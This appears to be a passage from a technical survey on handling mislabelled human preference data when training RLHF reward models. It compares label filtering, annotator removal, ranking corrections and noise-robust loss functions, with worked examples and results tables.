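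Reward models trained on the corrected labels were more stable across three sets of held-out labels. They also made PPO steadier when the researchers removed the drift penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policies clearly improved on harmful prompts and improved less on ordinary requests for help.

On the original human labels, however, the uncorrected reward model scored higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the noise. Overfitting can't fully explain the higher score if the noise is random, because no model can predict random errors on pairs it has never seen. The uncorrected model must have learned something regular about human choices that the correction removed. This could be a bias the labelers share or a real preference that GPT-4 lacks.

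A model trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences did not get the best results. Its training loss quickly fell to zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose, and Wang and colleagues think it had learned superficial patterns. Keeping only the labels with the highest model confidence may therefore produce a worse reward model.

### Asking models trained on other data

Ten models trained on the same labels can all learn the same mistake. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead used eight reward models that were trained mainly on other data and scored high on the RewardBench leaderboard. They counted how many of these models agreed with each HH-RLHF label.

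| Models that agree with the label | Share of all pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All 8 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 22.3% |

Yeh and colleagues also had three people recheck 40 pairs from each group and explain their answers. Unlike the original labelers, these people could say that both responses were good or both were bad. In the group where no model agreed with the original label, the researchers examined the pairs where the new majority also opposed it. They judged 64% of these labels to be plain mistakes. Most of the other cases involved differences of taste or two bad responses. The published percentages fit 21 mistakes among 33 pairs, so plain mistakes made up about half of the 40 labels sampled from this group.

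Of the pairs on which the three people disagreed, only 2% involved plain mistakes. In 37%, people applied different thresholds for what counted as good enough. In 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as a request for travel advice.

Based on these findings, Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that no model agreed with, deleted the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes because both responses were often bad, and kept everything else. They then used DPO to train one policy on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o judged the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, and the policy trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. This was better than any of the ten simpler filters they tried, including ones that deleted or reversed the 10% of labels scored lowest by models trained on HH-RLHF itself.

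The 77% includes ties, so it doesn't measure how often the cleaned data produced a better answer. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy on test preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they seem to have tested each model on its own version of the data. Some of the increase may therefore come from easier test labels.

### Filtering by loss during training

Filtering labels while the reward model trains takes less work. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong. However, filtering by the model's own loss will also remove correct labels that contradict the model's mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to correct.

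Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to avoid this by training two reward models together. Before each pass through the data, the researchers sort the pairs from the largest reward margin to the smallest, so that the models see easy pairs first. Both models calculate the loss for every pair in a batch, and each then trains on the pairs that had the lowest loss under the other model. The researchers dropped 20% of each batch when they had reversed 0% or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they had reversed 40%.

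The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models with 3 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filters by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Easy pairs first, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models filter for each other | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
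| Two models, easy pairs first | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

A model that filtered by its own loss did the worst of the four alternatives to ordinary training, which supports the worry about self-selection. Two models trained separately and then combined scored only 68.8% with no added label flips, so having two models does not by itself explain the benefit.

The results are weaker evidence that the method works by removing wrong labels. Its advantage over ordinary training was 11.1 percentage points with no added flips and 9.9 points with 40%. If the gain came mainly from removing the added errors, it should have grown with the number of errors. Putting easy pairs first improved results by about seven points without removing any labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF already contained errors, which may explain some of the gain on the unaltered data.

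The filter found many of the reversed labels. At a flip rate of 40%, 83% of the labels in the highest-loss 40% of pairs were wrong, compared with 78% when an ordinary reward model calculated the loss. Deleting those pairs would lower the flip rate in the remaining data from 40% to about 11%. By the rule that a label with flip rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² clean labels, the remaining 60% of the data would be worth about nine times as much as the full noisy dataset.

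The actual gain was much smaller on held-out pairs from the datasets used for training. At the 40% flip rate, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.1% on HH-RLHF and from 62.6% to 64.1% on UltraFeedback. The researchers dropped 30% of each batch rather than 40%, but this explains only part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the filter keeps labels the models can already predict, and the models learn less from them.

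Training two models takes more computation than training one of the same size, though a developer could also use the extra computation to train a larger model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two 3-billion-parameter models scored 77.2%, while one normally trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% and needed only slightly less computation.

*TREND* (2025) uses three reward models in the same way to train simulated robots. The models start from different weights and receive the data in different orders, which keeps them from becoming too similar. If they all made the same mistakes, exchanging data would be no better than filtering alone.

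### Leaving some labels unmatched

Pan and colleagues judge a label partly by the labels on similar responses. Their method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about matching two sets of things with the least total mismatch. It matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions but leaves some labels out.

A fixed language model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Write zᵢ for the embedding of response i, rᵢ for its recorded label and r̂ⱼ for the predicted label of response j. The method chooses weights Tᵢⱼ, which describe how much of label i to match with prediction j, by solving

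$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i,\hat r_j)\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} \le \frac1N, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} \le \frac1N, \qquad \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} = \kappa$$

where N is the number of responses and ℓ measures how badly a prediction fits a label. The cost is therefore low when the texts are similar and the prediction fits. If κ is 1, the method must match every label. If κ is 0.8, it can leave out the most expensive 20%. The reward model then takes one training step on the matched labels, and the process repeats.

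Suppose five responses are nearly identical, and the reward model gives each a 90% chance of being good. People labelled four of them good and one bad. With the usual logarithmic loss, matching a good label gives a loss of 0.11 and matching the bad one gives 2.30, so with κ at 0.8 the method leaves the bad label out. Without the distance term, the method could match the bad label to an unrelated response with a low prediction, where the loss would be small.

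Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the flip rate that Cleanlab estimates. Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF is doubtful and would mean discarding 39% of the labels, but they did not train on that dataset. They trained on the two-class versions of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF after reversing 20% of the training labels.

They compared their method with ordinary training and 15 other ways of handling noisy labels. These included Co-Teaching, an older method in which two networks exchange low-loss examples, and ILDE, which estimates how likely each label is for each example. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain.

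| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-Teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Optimal transport | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Optimal transport had the highest R² on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE was small, and ILDE had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer. Allowing the method to leave some labels unmatched seems to matter more than measuring similarity. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.279 without the distance term and 0.259 when the method kept that term but had to match every label.

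The benefit carried over to policies, though sometimes only slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, was 74.5%, up from 72.7% with ordinary reward training. On a second test, which used toxic requests, the share rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

The method assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. Two proofs that differ only by a minus sign may have almost the same embedding, though one is right and the other wrong. If most proofs similar to the correct one are wrong, its label will look like noise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, as they would if labelers shared a bias.

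### Removing annotators

A developer can remove all the labels from people who often disagree with others, instead of judging labels one by one. This requires a threshold for each person's agreement rate or estimated flip rate. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out labelers with low agreement and found that it did not help.

A rough calculation suggests why. If responses are nearly equal in quality, n labels with different flip rates are together worth

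$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-2\varepsilon_i)\Big)^2$$

clean labels. Adding a few labels from one more person increases this total as long as that person's value of 1 − 2ε is more than half the average for everyone else. If the others have a flip rate of 16%, a new labeler is worth keeping up to a flip rate of 33%. Even on the hardest summaries, the agreement figures for Stiennon and colleagues' least proficient labelers imply a flip rate of only about 23%.

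Removal makes more sense for people who guess, misunderstand the task or deliberately give bad answers. Someone who ranks every list from worst to best has a flip rate well above one half, and each of their lists does harm. But removal can exclude people with unusual tastes, who look careless by this measure, and so change which responses the reward model scores highly.

### Filtering a full ranking

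All the filters above score single responses or separate pairs, so using them on full rankings requires deciding what to delete. Suppose the correct order of five responses is A, B, C, D, E, but the labeler misses a serious fault in E and records A, E, B, C, D. Three of the ten implied pairs are wrong: E over B, E over C and E over D.

A group of reward models gives the responses average scores of 2.0 for A, 1.2 for B, 0.6 for C, −0.1 for D and −0.8 for E. The margins for the three wrong labels are −2.0, −1.4 and −0.7, and all the others are positive. Deleting pairs with a margin below −1 removes only two of the three errors.

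| What the developer does | Pairs left | Wrong pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 |
| Delete pairs with a margin below −1 | 8 | 1 |
| Delete every pair with a negative margin | 7 | 0 |
| Delete E from the list | 6 | 0 |
| Move E to the bottom | 10 | 0 |
| Ignore the order of the last three places | 7 | 3 |
| Delete the whole list | 0 | 0 |

Looking at the whole list helps because all three negative margins involve E. This suggests one misplaced response rather than three separate mistakes, and makes the weak case of E over D more suspicious than it would be alone.

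The pattern can also arise by chance, particularly in a short list. Five responses can be ordered in 15 ways that reverse exactly three pairs, and four of those move a single response three places. With nine responses, 1,230 orders reverse exactly six pairs, and only six of those move a single response six places. A single response that accounts for all the contradictions is therefore much better evidence in a long list.

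Even in a long list, the pattern doesn't show whether the labeler or the reward models made the mistake. If E is the second-best response and the models score it too low, the scores will look the same. Moving E to the bottom would then turn three correct labels into wrong ones. Deleting E is safer but discards four pairs, including A over E, which is correct in either case.

The most useful new comparison is between E and C, the middle of the three responses that may have been wrongly ranked below E. If C wins, B should also beat E, because the labeler ranked B above C. If E wins, it should also beat D. Either result settles two of the three suspect pairs, provided that the new judgement and the rest of the ranking are correct.

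The training loss also limits what a developer can do about a suspect label. With rank breaking, a developer can delete any pair. Reversing one pair is riskier, because it creates a loop unless the two responses are adjacent in the ranking. For example, if a list ranks E over B and B over C, and the developer reverses only E over C, the data will contain E over B, B over C and C over E. The full Plackett-Luce loss requires an order, so the developer has to move or delete a response, cut off the lower ranks or discard the list.

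Ignoring the lower ranks works badly here because the misplaced response is near the top. It removes three correct pairs and keeps all three errors. This method is better suited to a labeler who rushes the lower ranks.

Discarding a whole list makes sense only when the labeler seems to have guessed or reversed the scale. Kendall's tau between this list and the model scores is 0.4, so the two agree on most pairs. But for short lists, this is weak evidence that the labeler wasn't guessing. Random ordering would give a tau of at least 0.4 about 24% of the time with five responses, compared with 6% with nine.

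Dropping a fixed share of pairs can also damage a ranking that has no errors. If the labeler had recorded A, B, C, D, E, the four neighbouring pairs would have the smallest margins and therefore the highest losses. A rule that drops 20% of the ten pairs would remove two of these, and one that drops 40% would remove all four. The remaining pairs would include A over C but no direct comparison of A with B or B with C.

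### Hard cases and minority views

A high loss means that the model gives a label a low probability, which is also true of many honest minority judgements. Suppose 70% of people prefer a direct recommendation and 30% prefer to see both sides. Deleting the 20% of labels with the highest loss would remove two thirds of the minority's answers. The majority's share would rise from 70% to 87.5%, and the fitted margin from 0.85 to 1.95. Reversing those labels instead would raise the share to 90% and the margin to 2.20.

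Filtering labels on near-ties can replace attenuation with overconfidence, even when the deleted labels involved no mistakes. If a filter deletes half of the reversals that the Bradley-Terry model expects, it doubles the odds in favour of the better response and adds ln 2, or 0.69, to every fitted margin. A pair with a true margin of 1 then has a fitted margin of 1.69.

Yeh and colleagues' committee avoids learning HH-RLHF's labeling errors, but its members may have biases of their own. According to the paper, such models typically train on datasets like UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Cleaning human labels this way may partly replace human preferences with GPT-4's. GPT-4o then judged the policies, so the test would probably not reveal this. In a better test, people would compare the policies without knowing which data had produced each one.

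Some evidence suggests that removing hard pairs does little harm. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on different subsets, each half the size of the full dataset, and used each model to train a policy. They then used GPT-4 to judge the policies' answers against reference answers.

| Training pairs | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
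| Low loss throughout training | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| High loss and low accuracy | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Unstable loss and near-random predictions | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

The easier half gave better results than the full dataset. The pairs with unstable losses, many of which people also found hard to judge, led to the most defeats on helpfulness. These results support filtering, but they don't show how well the reward model separates two good answers, which matters more as the policy improves and stops producing obviously bad responses. Wang and colleagues' poor result with the most extreme 10% also suggests that developers can select too heavily for easy pairs.

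### Rechecking and down-weighting

People can recheck flagged labels instead of letting a model decide. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to look again when every reward model disagrees with their label, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models split. They did not test this as a way to collect data, but their small recheck suggests it could save effort. About half of the sampled labels that all eight models disagreed with were clear mistakes, so rechecking such labels should find about three times as many errors as rechecking the same number of random labels if 16% of those were flipped.

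Of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, about 11,400 have a label that matches none of the models' votes. Asking three people about each of these pairs would take about 34,000 judgements, roughly a fifth as many as relabelling every pair once. The new annotators should not see the original label or the models' votes, since either could influence their answers. They should also be able to say that neither response is better.

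Rechecking some labels the filter did not flag would also help. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate how much to remove. If experts do the relabelling, the same sample can show how many errors the filter misses and whether it mostly flags labels from certain people or on certain topics.

Giving suspect labels less weight is a compromise between keeping and deleting them. If a label has probability p of being correct and the responses are close in quality, the best weight is roughly proportional to 2p − 1. A label with a 90% chance of being right gets a weight of 0.8, one with a 60% chance gets 0.2, and one with a 50% chance gets 0. Reversing a label is worthwhile only if it is more likely wrong than right. Even then, a label with a 60% chance of being wrong should get a weight of only 0.2 after reversal, whereas reversing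 it without reweighting gives it full weight.

Because p is hard to estimate, methods usually use some feature of training instead. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose reward margins are fragile, meaning that a small change to the model would shrink them considerably. It reports better accuracy than other noise-resistant methods on HH-RLHF, both with random flips and with flips that favoured shorter responses. The second test is more useful because consistent bias is harder to filter out than random error. But the bias was artificial, and a preference that the starting model already shares might not produce fragile margins.

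Down-weighting suspect pairs can fail badly when there is a lot of noise. Zhang and colleagues tested ROPO, which uses this approach, on reward models trained on HH-RLHF. ROPO's RewardBench accuracy was 72.5% with no added label flips and 72.9% with 20% of labels flipped, well above ordinary training in both cases. With 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 51.3%, while ordinary training reached 64.4%.

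## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, a developer can keep them all and change the training loss to allow for errors. Write ℓ(m) for the Bradley-Terry loss when the reward model puts the recorded winner ahead by a margin of m. If the label is wrong, the correct loss is ℓ(−m). Label smoothing adds some of this second loss, while the unbiased correction subtracts it:

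$$\ell_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Label smoothing penalises large margins, while the unbiased correction rewards them. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, label smoothing equals the ordinary loss plus εm, and the unbiased correction equals the ordinary loss minus εm/(1 − 2ε).

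A third option, forward correction, keeps the usual likelihood but replaces the predicted win rate σ(m) with ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m), the rate expected when each label is flipped with probability ε.

Suppose A's true margin over B is 2, the reward model has already learned it, and ε is 0.2. For each training loss, the table shows its value for a correct label and for a wrong one, its average when 20% of labels are wrong, and the margin it would produce with unlimited data.

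| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Average | Margin learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Unbiased correction | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Forward correction | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.51 | 2.00 |

Only the unbiased correction has the same average, 0.13, as the ordinary loss on clean labels. But its variance is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times that of the ordinary loss, or 2.8 times here. A wrong label changes the loss by 3.33 instead of 2, so a few extra wrong labels can do more damage in a small dataset.

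Label smoothing makes attenuation worse. Flips have already reduced the margin from 2 to 0.99, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.56. But smoothing also limits memorisation, because with smoothing at 0.2 the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of 1.39. The loss under the unbiased correction has no lower bound, so the correction is riskier for a large network that sees the same labels many times.

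The losses also differ in how they handle a label that contradicts the model. If the model puts the recorded loser ahead by 4, the ordinary loss pushes the margin towards the label with a strength of 0.98. Smoothing reduces this to 0.78, the unbiased correction raises it to 1.32, and forward correction cuts it to 0.05. Under forward correction, labels that strongly contradict the model's scores therefore have almost no effect on training, which helps only if the model is right.

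### From classification to preferences

Natarajan and colleagues introduced the unbiased correction for classification in 2013. As *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains, their version allows different error rates for the two classes. In preference data, this could help if labelers favor whichever response appears first, because they would then make more mistakes when the second response is better. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) notes that the correction can make a convex loss, in which every local minimum is global, non-convex. The Bradley-Terry loss stays convex in the margin, because the correction only subtracts a multiple of the margin.

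*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the correction to preference pairs. It includes a proof that, with a known flip rate ε and simplifying assumptions about the policy, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as with clean labels. The same multiplier applies to ordinary training on noisy pairs, so the correction removes the bias but does not recover the lost information.

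They tested it by training a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations of each opening, compared them in pairs using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of the labels. The table gives the average true reward of the finished policies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training loss | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
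| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Unbiased correction, 40% flipped | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These conditions suited the unbiased correction. Every pair had the same chance of having its label flipped, and the researchers had dropped pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.1 or less. Training made only 1.6 passes over the data, which left little opportunity to memorise labels.

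In a test on HH-RLHF dialogue, they assumed a flip rate of 10% and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The unbiased correction improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. This test is more realistic, but it evaluates the policy loss rather than a separate reward model.

### What happens when the flip rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Overestimating the rate does more harm than underestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the true margin is 2, a developer who assumes 10% will get a margin of 1.30 from the unbiased correction, which is too small but closer to 2 than the 0.99 from ordinary training. Assuming 25% gives 3.10. Assuming anything above about 27% gives no finite answer, because the better response wins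 more often than the assumed flip rate allows, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Larger margins leave even less room for error. For a true margin of 4, the limit is 21%, barely above the true rate, so it is safer to guess low.

Estimating the flip rate from agreement rates is risky because it counts near-ties as errors. If near-ties alone produce an apparent flip rate of 16%, correcting for it would push every margin above about 1.7 towards infinity.

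### Estimating a separate error rate for each response

One flip rate can't describe data in which some labels are obvious and others are close to guesses. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, who also developed the optimal-transport filter) estimates separate error rates for each response. The method uses labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it needs two rates: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad response gets a good one.

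Noisy labels alone generally can't reveal these rates. If a type of response often gets bad labels, it may be bad, or it may be good and often misjudged. CleanRM uses a small set of clean labels, for instance from expert checks, to tell the difference:

1. A small network predicts μ and ν for each response with a noisy label.
2. The method converts each label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
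3. Optimal transport matches the corrected labels with the clean ones, and the network adjusts its rates to reduce the total cost.
4. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with the unbiased correction, using each response's own rates.

Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of good responses (μ = 0.2) and 10% of bad ones (ν = 0.1). A good label then becomes 1.29 and a bad label becomes −0.14. Good responses receive 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the other 20%, so their average is 1. The average for bad responses is 0.

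Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the estimated rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1. They also prove that the estimates approach the true rates if the corrected labels come to match the clean ones for every kind of response, but this condition is hard to verify with few clean labels.

The experiment kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with error rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. The table gives R² on clean test labels, where a negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average. TrainRef is the strongest competing method that also uses clean labels.

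| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased correction, one rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, separate rates | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate rates clearly helped, and the unbiased correction did better than forward correction when both used them. But CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets, so its advantage depends partly on the measure. The simulated errors also followed a model's predictions, so another model can probably learn them more easily than real labelers' mistakes.

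On UltraFeedback, the benefit of extra clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. CleanRM also improved policies. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, the HarmBench safety score was 79.4% with CleanRM, 74.9% with TrainRef and 66.5% with ordinary reward training.

### Making the reward model harder to mislead

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) change how the reward model calculates a score, rather than estimating error rates. The model represents each response as a list of non-negative factors, multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight that is the same for all responses, and adds up the results.

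The method assigns each factor and weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training penalises distributions that move far from a starting assumption that favours values near zero. A feature that appears in only a few pairs therefore needs strong support from their labels to affect the reward. This should limit the harm from chance patterns in wrong labels. The method does not undo attenuation, because the model still fits the recorded win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula.

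The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench after training on 40,000 pairs, with two small language models from Google as starting points.

| Starting model | Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 25% | 61.1% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 75.7% | 76.6% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 67.5% | 74.7% | 80.6% |

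The non-negative model led in every row, but its lead over the ordinary loss grew with noise for only one of the two starting models. For Gemma 2B, the lead was already eight points with no added flips, so some of the gain must come from something other than tolerance of flips. With 400,000 pairs and 25% flipped, the lead was about three points for both starting models. Duan and colleagues report gains of up to 16.7% in a separate test with up to 40% of labels flipped.

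The method may also reduce some shared biases. On the hard section of RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. A correction for random flips can't be expected to reduce this correlation. The method adds 1.3% to the training time of a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Using the strength of a preference

Labelers often know when a choice is close, and some datasets record how strong each preference is. Some developers give strong preferences up to three times the weight of slight ones. Others smooth slight preferences more, for example by treating "slightly better" as a 75% chance of winning and "significantly better" as 95%. Developers have to choose these weights and probabilities themselves.

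Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data instead. Their ordinal loss divides the range of reward margins into intervals, one for each answer on the scale. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the lower and upper thresholds for "slightly better", and s is A's reward minus B's, then

$$P(\text{A slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s)$$

The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded answer. The model learns the thresholds and the rewards together, and a middle interval represents ties.

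Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values for preferences in the other direction. The table shows how strongly one label pushes A's margin up or down, depending on the current margin.

| Label | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins (ordinary loss) | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Tie | 0 | −0.44 | −0.89 |
| A slightly better | +0.44 | 0 | −0.74 |
| A much better | +0.95 | +0.88 | +0.50 |

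Under the ordinal loss, a "slightly better" label raises the margin only up to 1 and lowers it beyond that. This helps prevent the model from giving large margins to near-ties it has memorised. But the ordinal loss does not allow for misclicks, and a mistaken "much better" does more harm than a mistaken label does under the ordinary loss.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the ordinal loss with three simpler ways of using strength. The version with matching positive and negative thresholds beat all three in seven of the 12 combinations of starting model, dataset and benchmark, but the results varied with the starting model. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, this version scored 84.3% on RewardBench with Llama, against 80.2% for the best alternative, but 76.8% against 80.7% with Zephyr. It was much better at predicting strength, coming within one level of the human answer on 72.5% of test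 pairs, compared with at most 48.7% for reward models that were trained with the simpler methods and had thresholds fitted afterwards.

*ResponseRank* infers preference strength when the data has no reliable ratings of it. It uses other signals, such as how quickly an annotator answered, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Some annotators answer everything slowly, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, adds an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero at the end, and applies the Plackett-Luce formula to the reward margins. If a group has only one real comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

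Suppose one person made a fast choice and a slow one, and the reward model currently gives them margins of 2 and 0.5. The ordinary loss pushes the fast choice's margin up by 0.12 and the slow one's by 0.38. ResponseRank pushes them up by 0.26 and 0.21, so the slow choice, which is probably less certain, has less influence than the fast one.

Real response times did not work well, perhaps because MultiPref annotators also had to give reasons and other ratings, which could hide the link between speed and certainty. Stated preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement is expensive because every pair needs several annotations. It could also reinforce a shared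 bias by treating agreement on a biased choice as a strong preference.

### Carrying the corrections over to rankings

A developer can break a ranking into pairs and apply the unbiased correction to each. The corrected loss is still right on average if every pair has the same flip rate, but its variance is higher than with separately labeled pairs because errors within a ranking are correlated.

Noise that depends on a response's rank is a bigger problem. If labelers pick the best response correctly but guess the order of the rest, applying the average flip rate to every pair would greatly inflate the best response's margins, even though its labels were correct.

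Chowdhury and colleagues also give an unbiased version of the Plackett-Luce loss. If N is the number of possible rankings, L(π) is the ordinary loss for the recorded ranking π, and ε is now the probability that the ranking as a whole is wrong, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{(N-1-\varepsilon)\,L(\pi) - \varepsilon \sum_{\pi' \neq \pi} L(\pi')}{(1-\varepsilon)N - 1}$$

With two responses, this is the pairwise correction. With more than two, it assumes that every wrong order is equally likely, so swapping two neighbours is no more common than reversing the whole list. That assumption could fit labelers who sometimes submit a random order, but not labelers who become less careful further down the list.

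A better match for that pattern is to treat each choice in the Plackett-Luce formula differently. A developer can give later choices less weight in the loss or, as in the econometric stage-scale model, multiply the rewards by a smaller scale in those choices. These are not the same. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and labelers make the second choice with a scale of 0.3. With unlimited data, the losses give these margins:

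| Loss | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Plackett-Luce | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Second choice at half weight | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| First choice only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second choice with a scale of 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving the noisy choice a lower weight reduces its influence, but the loss still treats it as evidence of a small margin. Using the correct scale removes the bias and keeps the information. Truncating the ranking after the first choice also removes the bias. At a scale of 0.3, truncation loses little information, because a choice between nearly equal responses carries only 9% as much information as a careful one. At a scale of 0.8, such a choice carries 64% as much, so truncation would waste information.

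Leaving out tied pairs, as the InstructGPT team did and *ResponseRank* does, can inflate the margins fitted to the remaining pairs. If labelers follow the ordinal model with tie thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, fitting only the untied answers turns a margin of 2 into 2.38. A developer can avoid this by breaking the ranking into pairs and using the ordinal loss with three answers (better, tied and worse). Another option is to add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every order consistent with the tie, but this ignores the evidence that the tied responses are close in quality.

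Among the studies discussed here, only those from survey research have dealt with careless lower ranks by fitting a separate scale for each choice or comparing full rankings with truncated ones. Chowdhury and colleagues present their ranking correction as an extension of the theory, and Pan and colleagues leave pairs and lists to future work.

### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | What the developer needs | Where researchers tested it |
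|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | An amount of smoothing | Reward models trained on pairs |
| Unbiased correction | An accurate flip rate that is the same for all pairs | Reward models trained on pairs |
| CleanRM | Some clean labels | Reward models trained on single responses |
| Non-negative model | A strength for the penalty | Reward models trained on pairs |
| Ordinal loss | Labels that record strength | Reward models trained on pairs |
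| ResponseRank | A reliable sign of strength | Reward models trained on pairs |
| Scale for each choice | The order in which labelers made their choices | Surveys |
| Truncated ranking loss | The rank at which labelers become unreliable | Surveys |

Label smoothing and the non-negative model are the easiest to try on existing data, because a poor setting usually reduces accuracy somewhat instead of making margins grow without limit. Developers can choose the setting by testing on a small set of carefully checked labels.

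A developer doesn't need to know the scales for each choice beforehand. But if the Plackett-Luce model is wrong, the estimated scales may be too low, and the correction would then exaggerate the margins between lower-ranked responses. Carefully ranking a sample of lists a second time would provide a check and supply the clean labels that a version of CleanRM for rankings would need.
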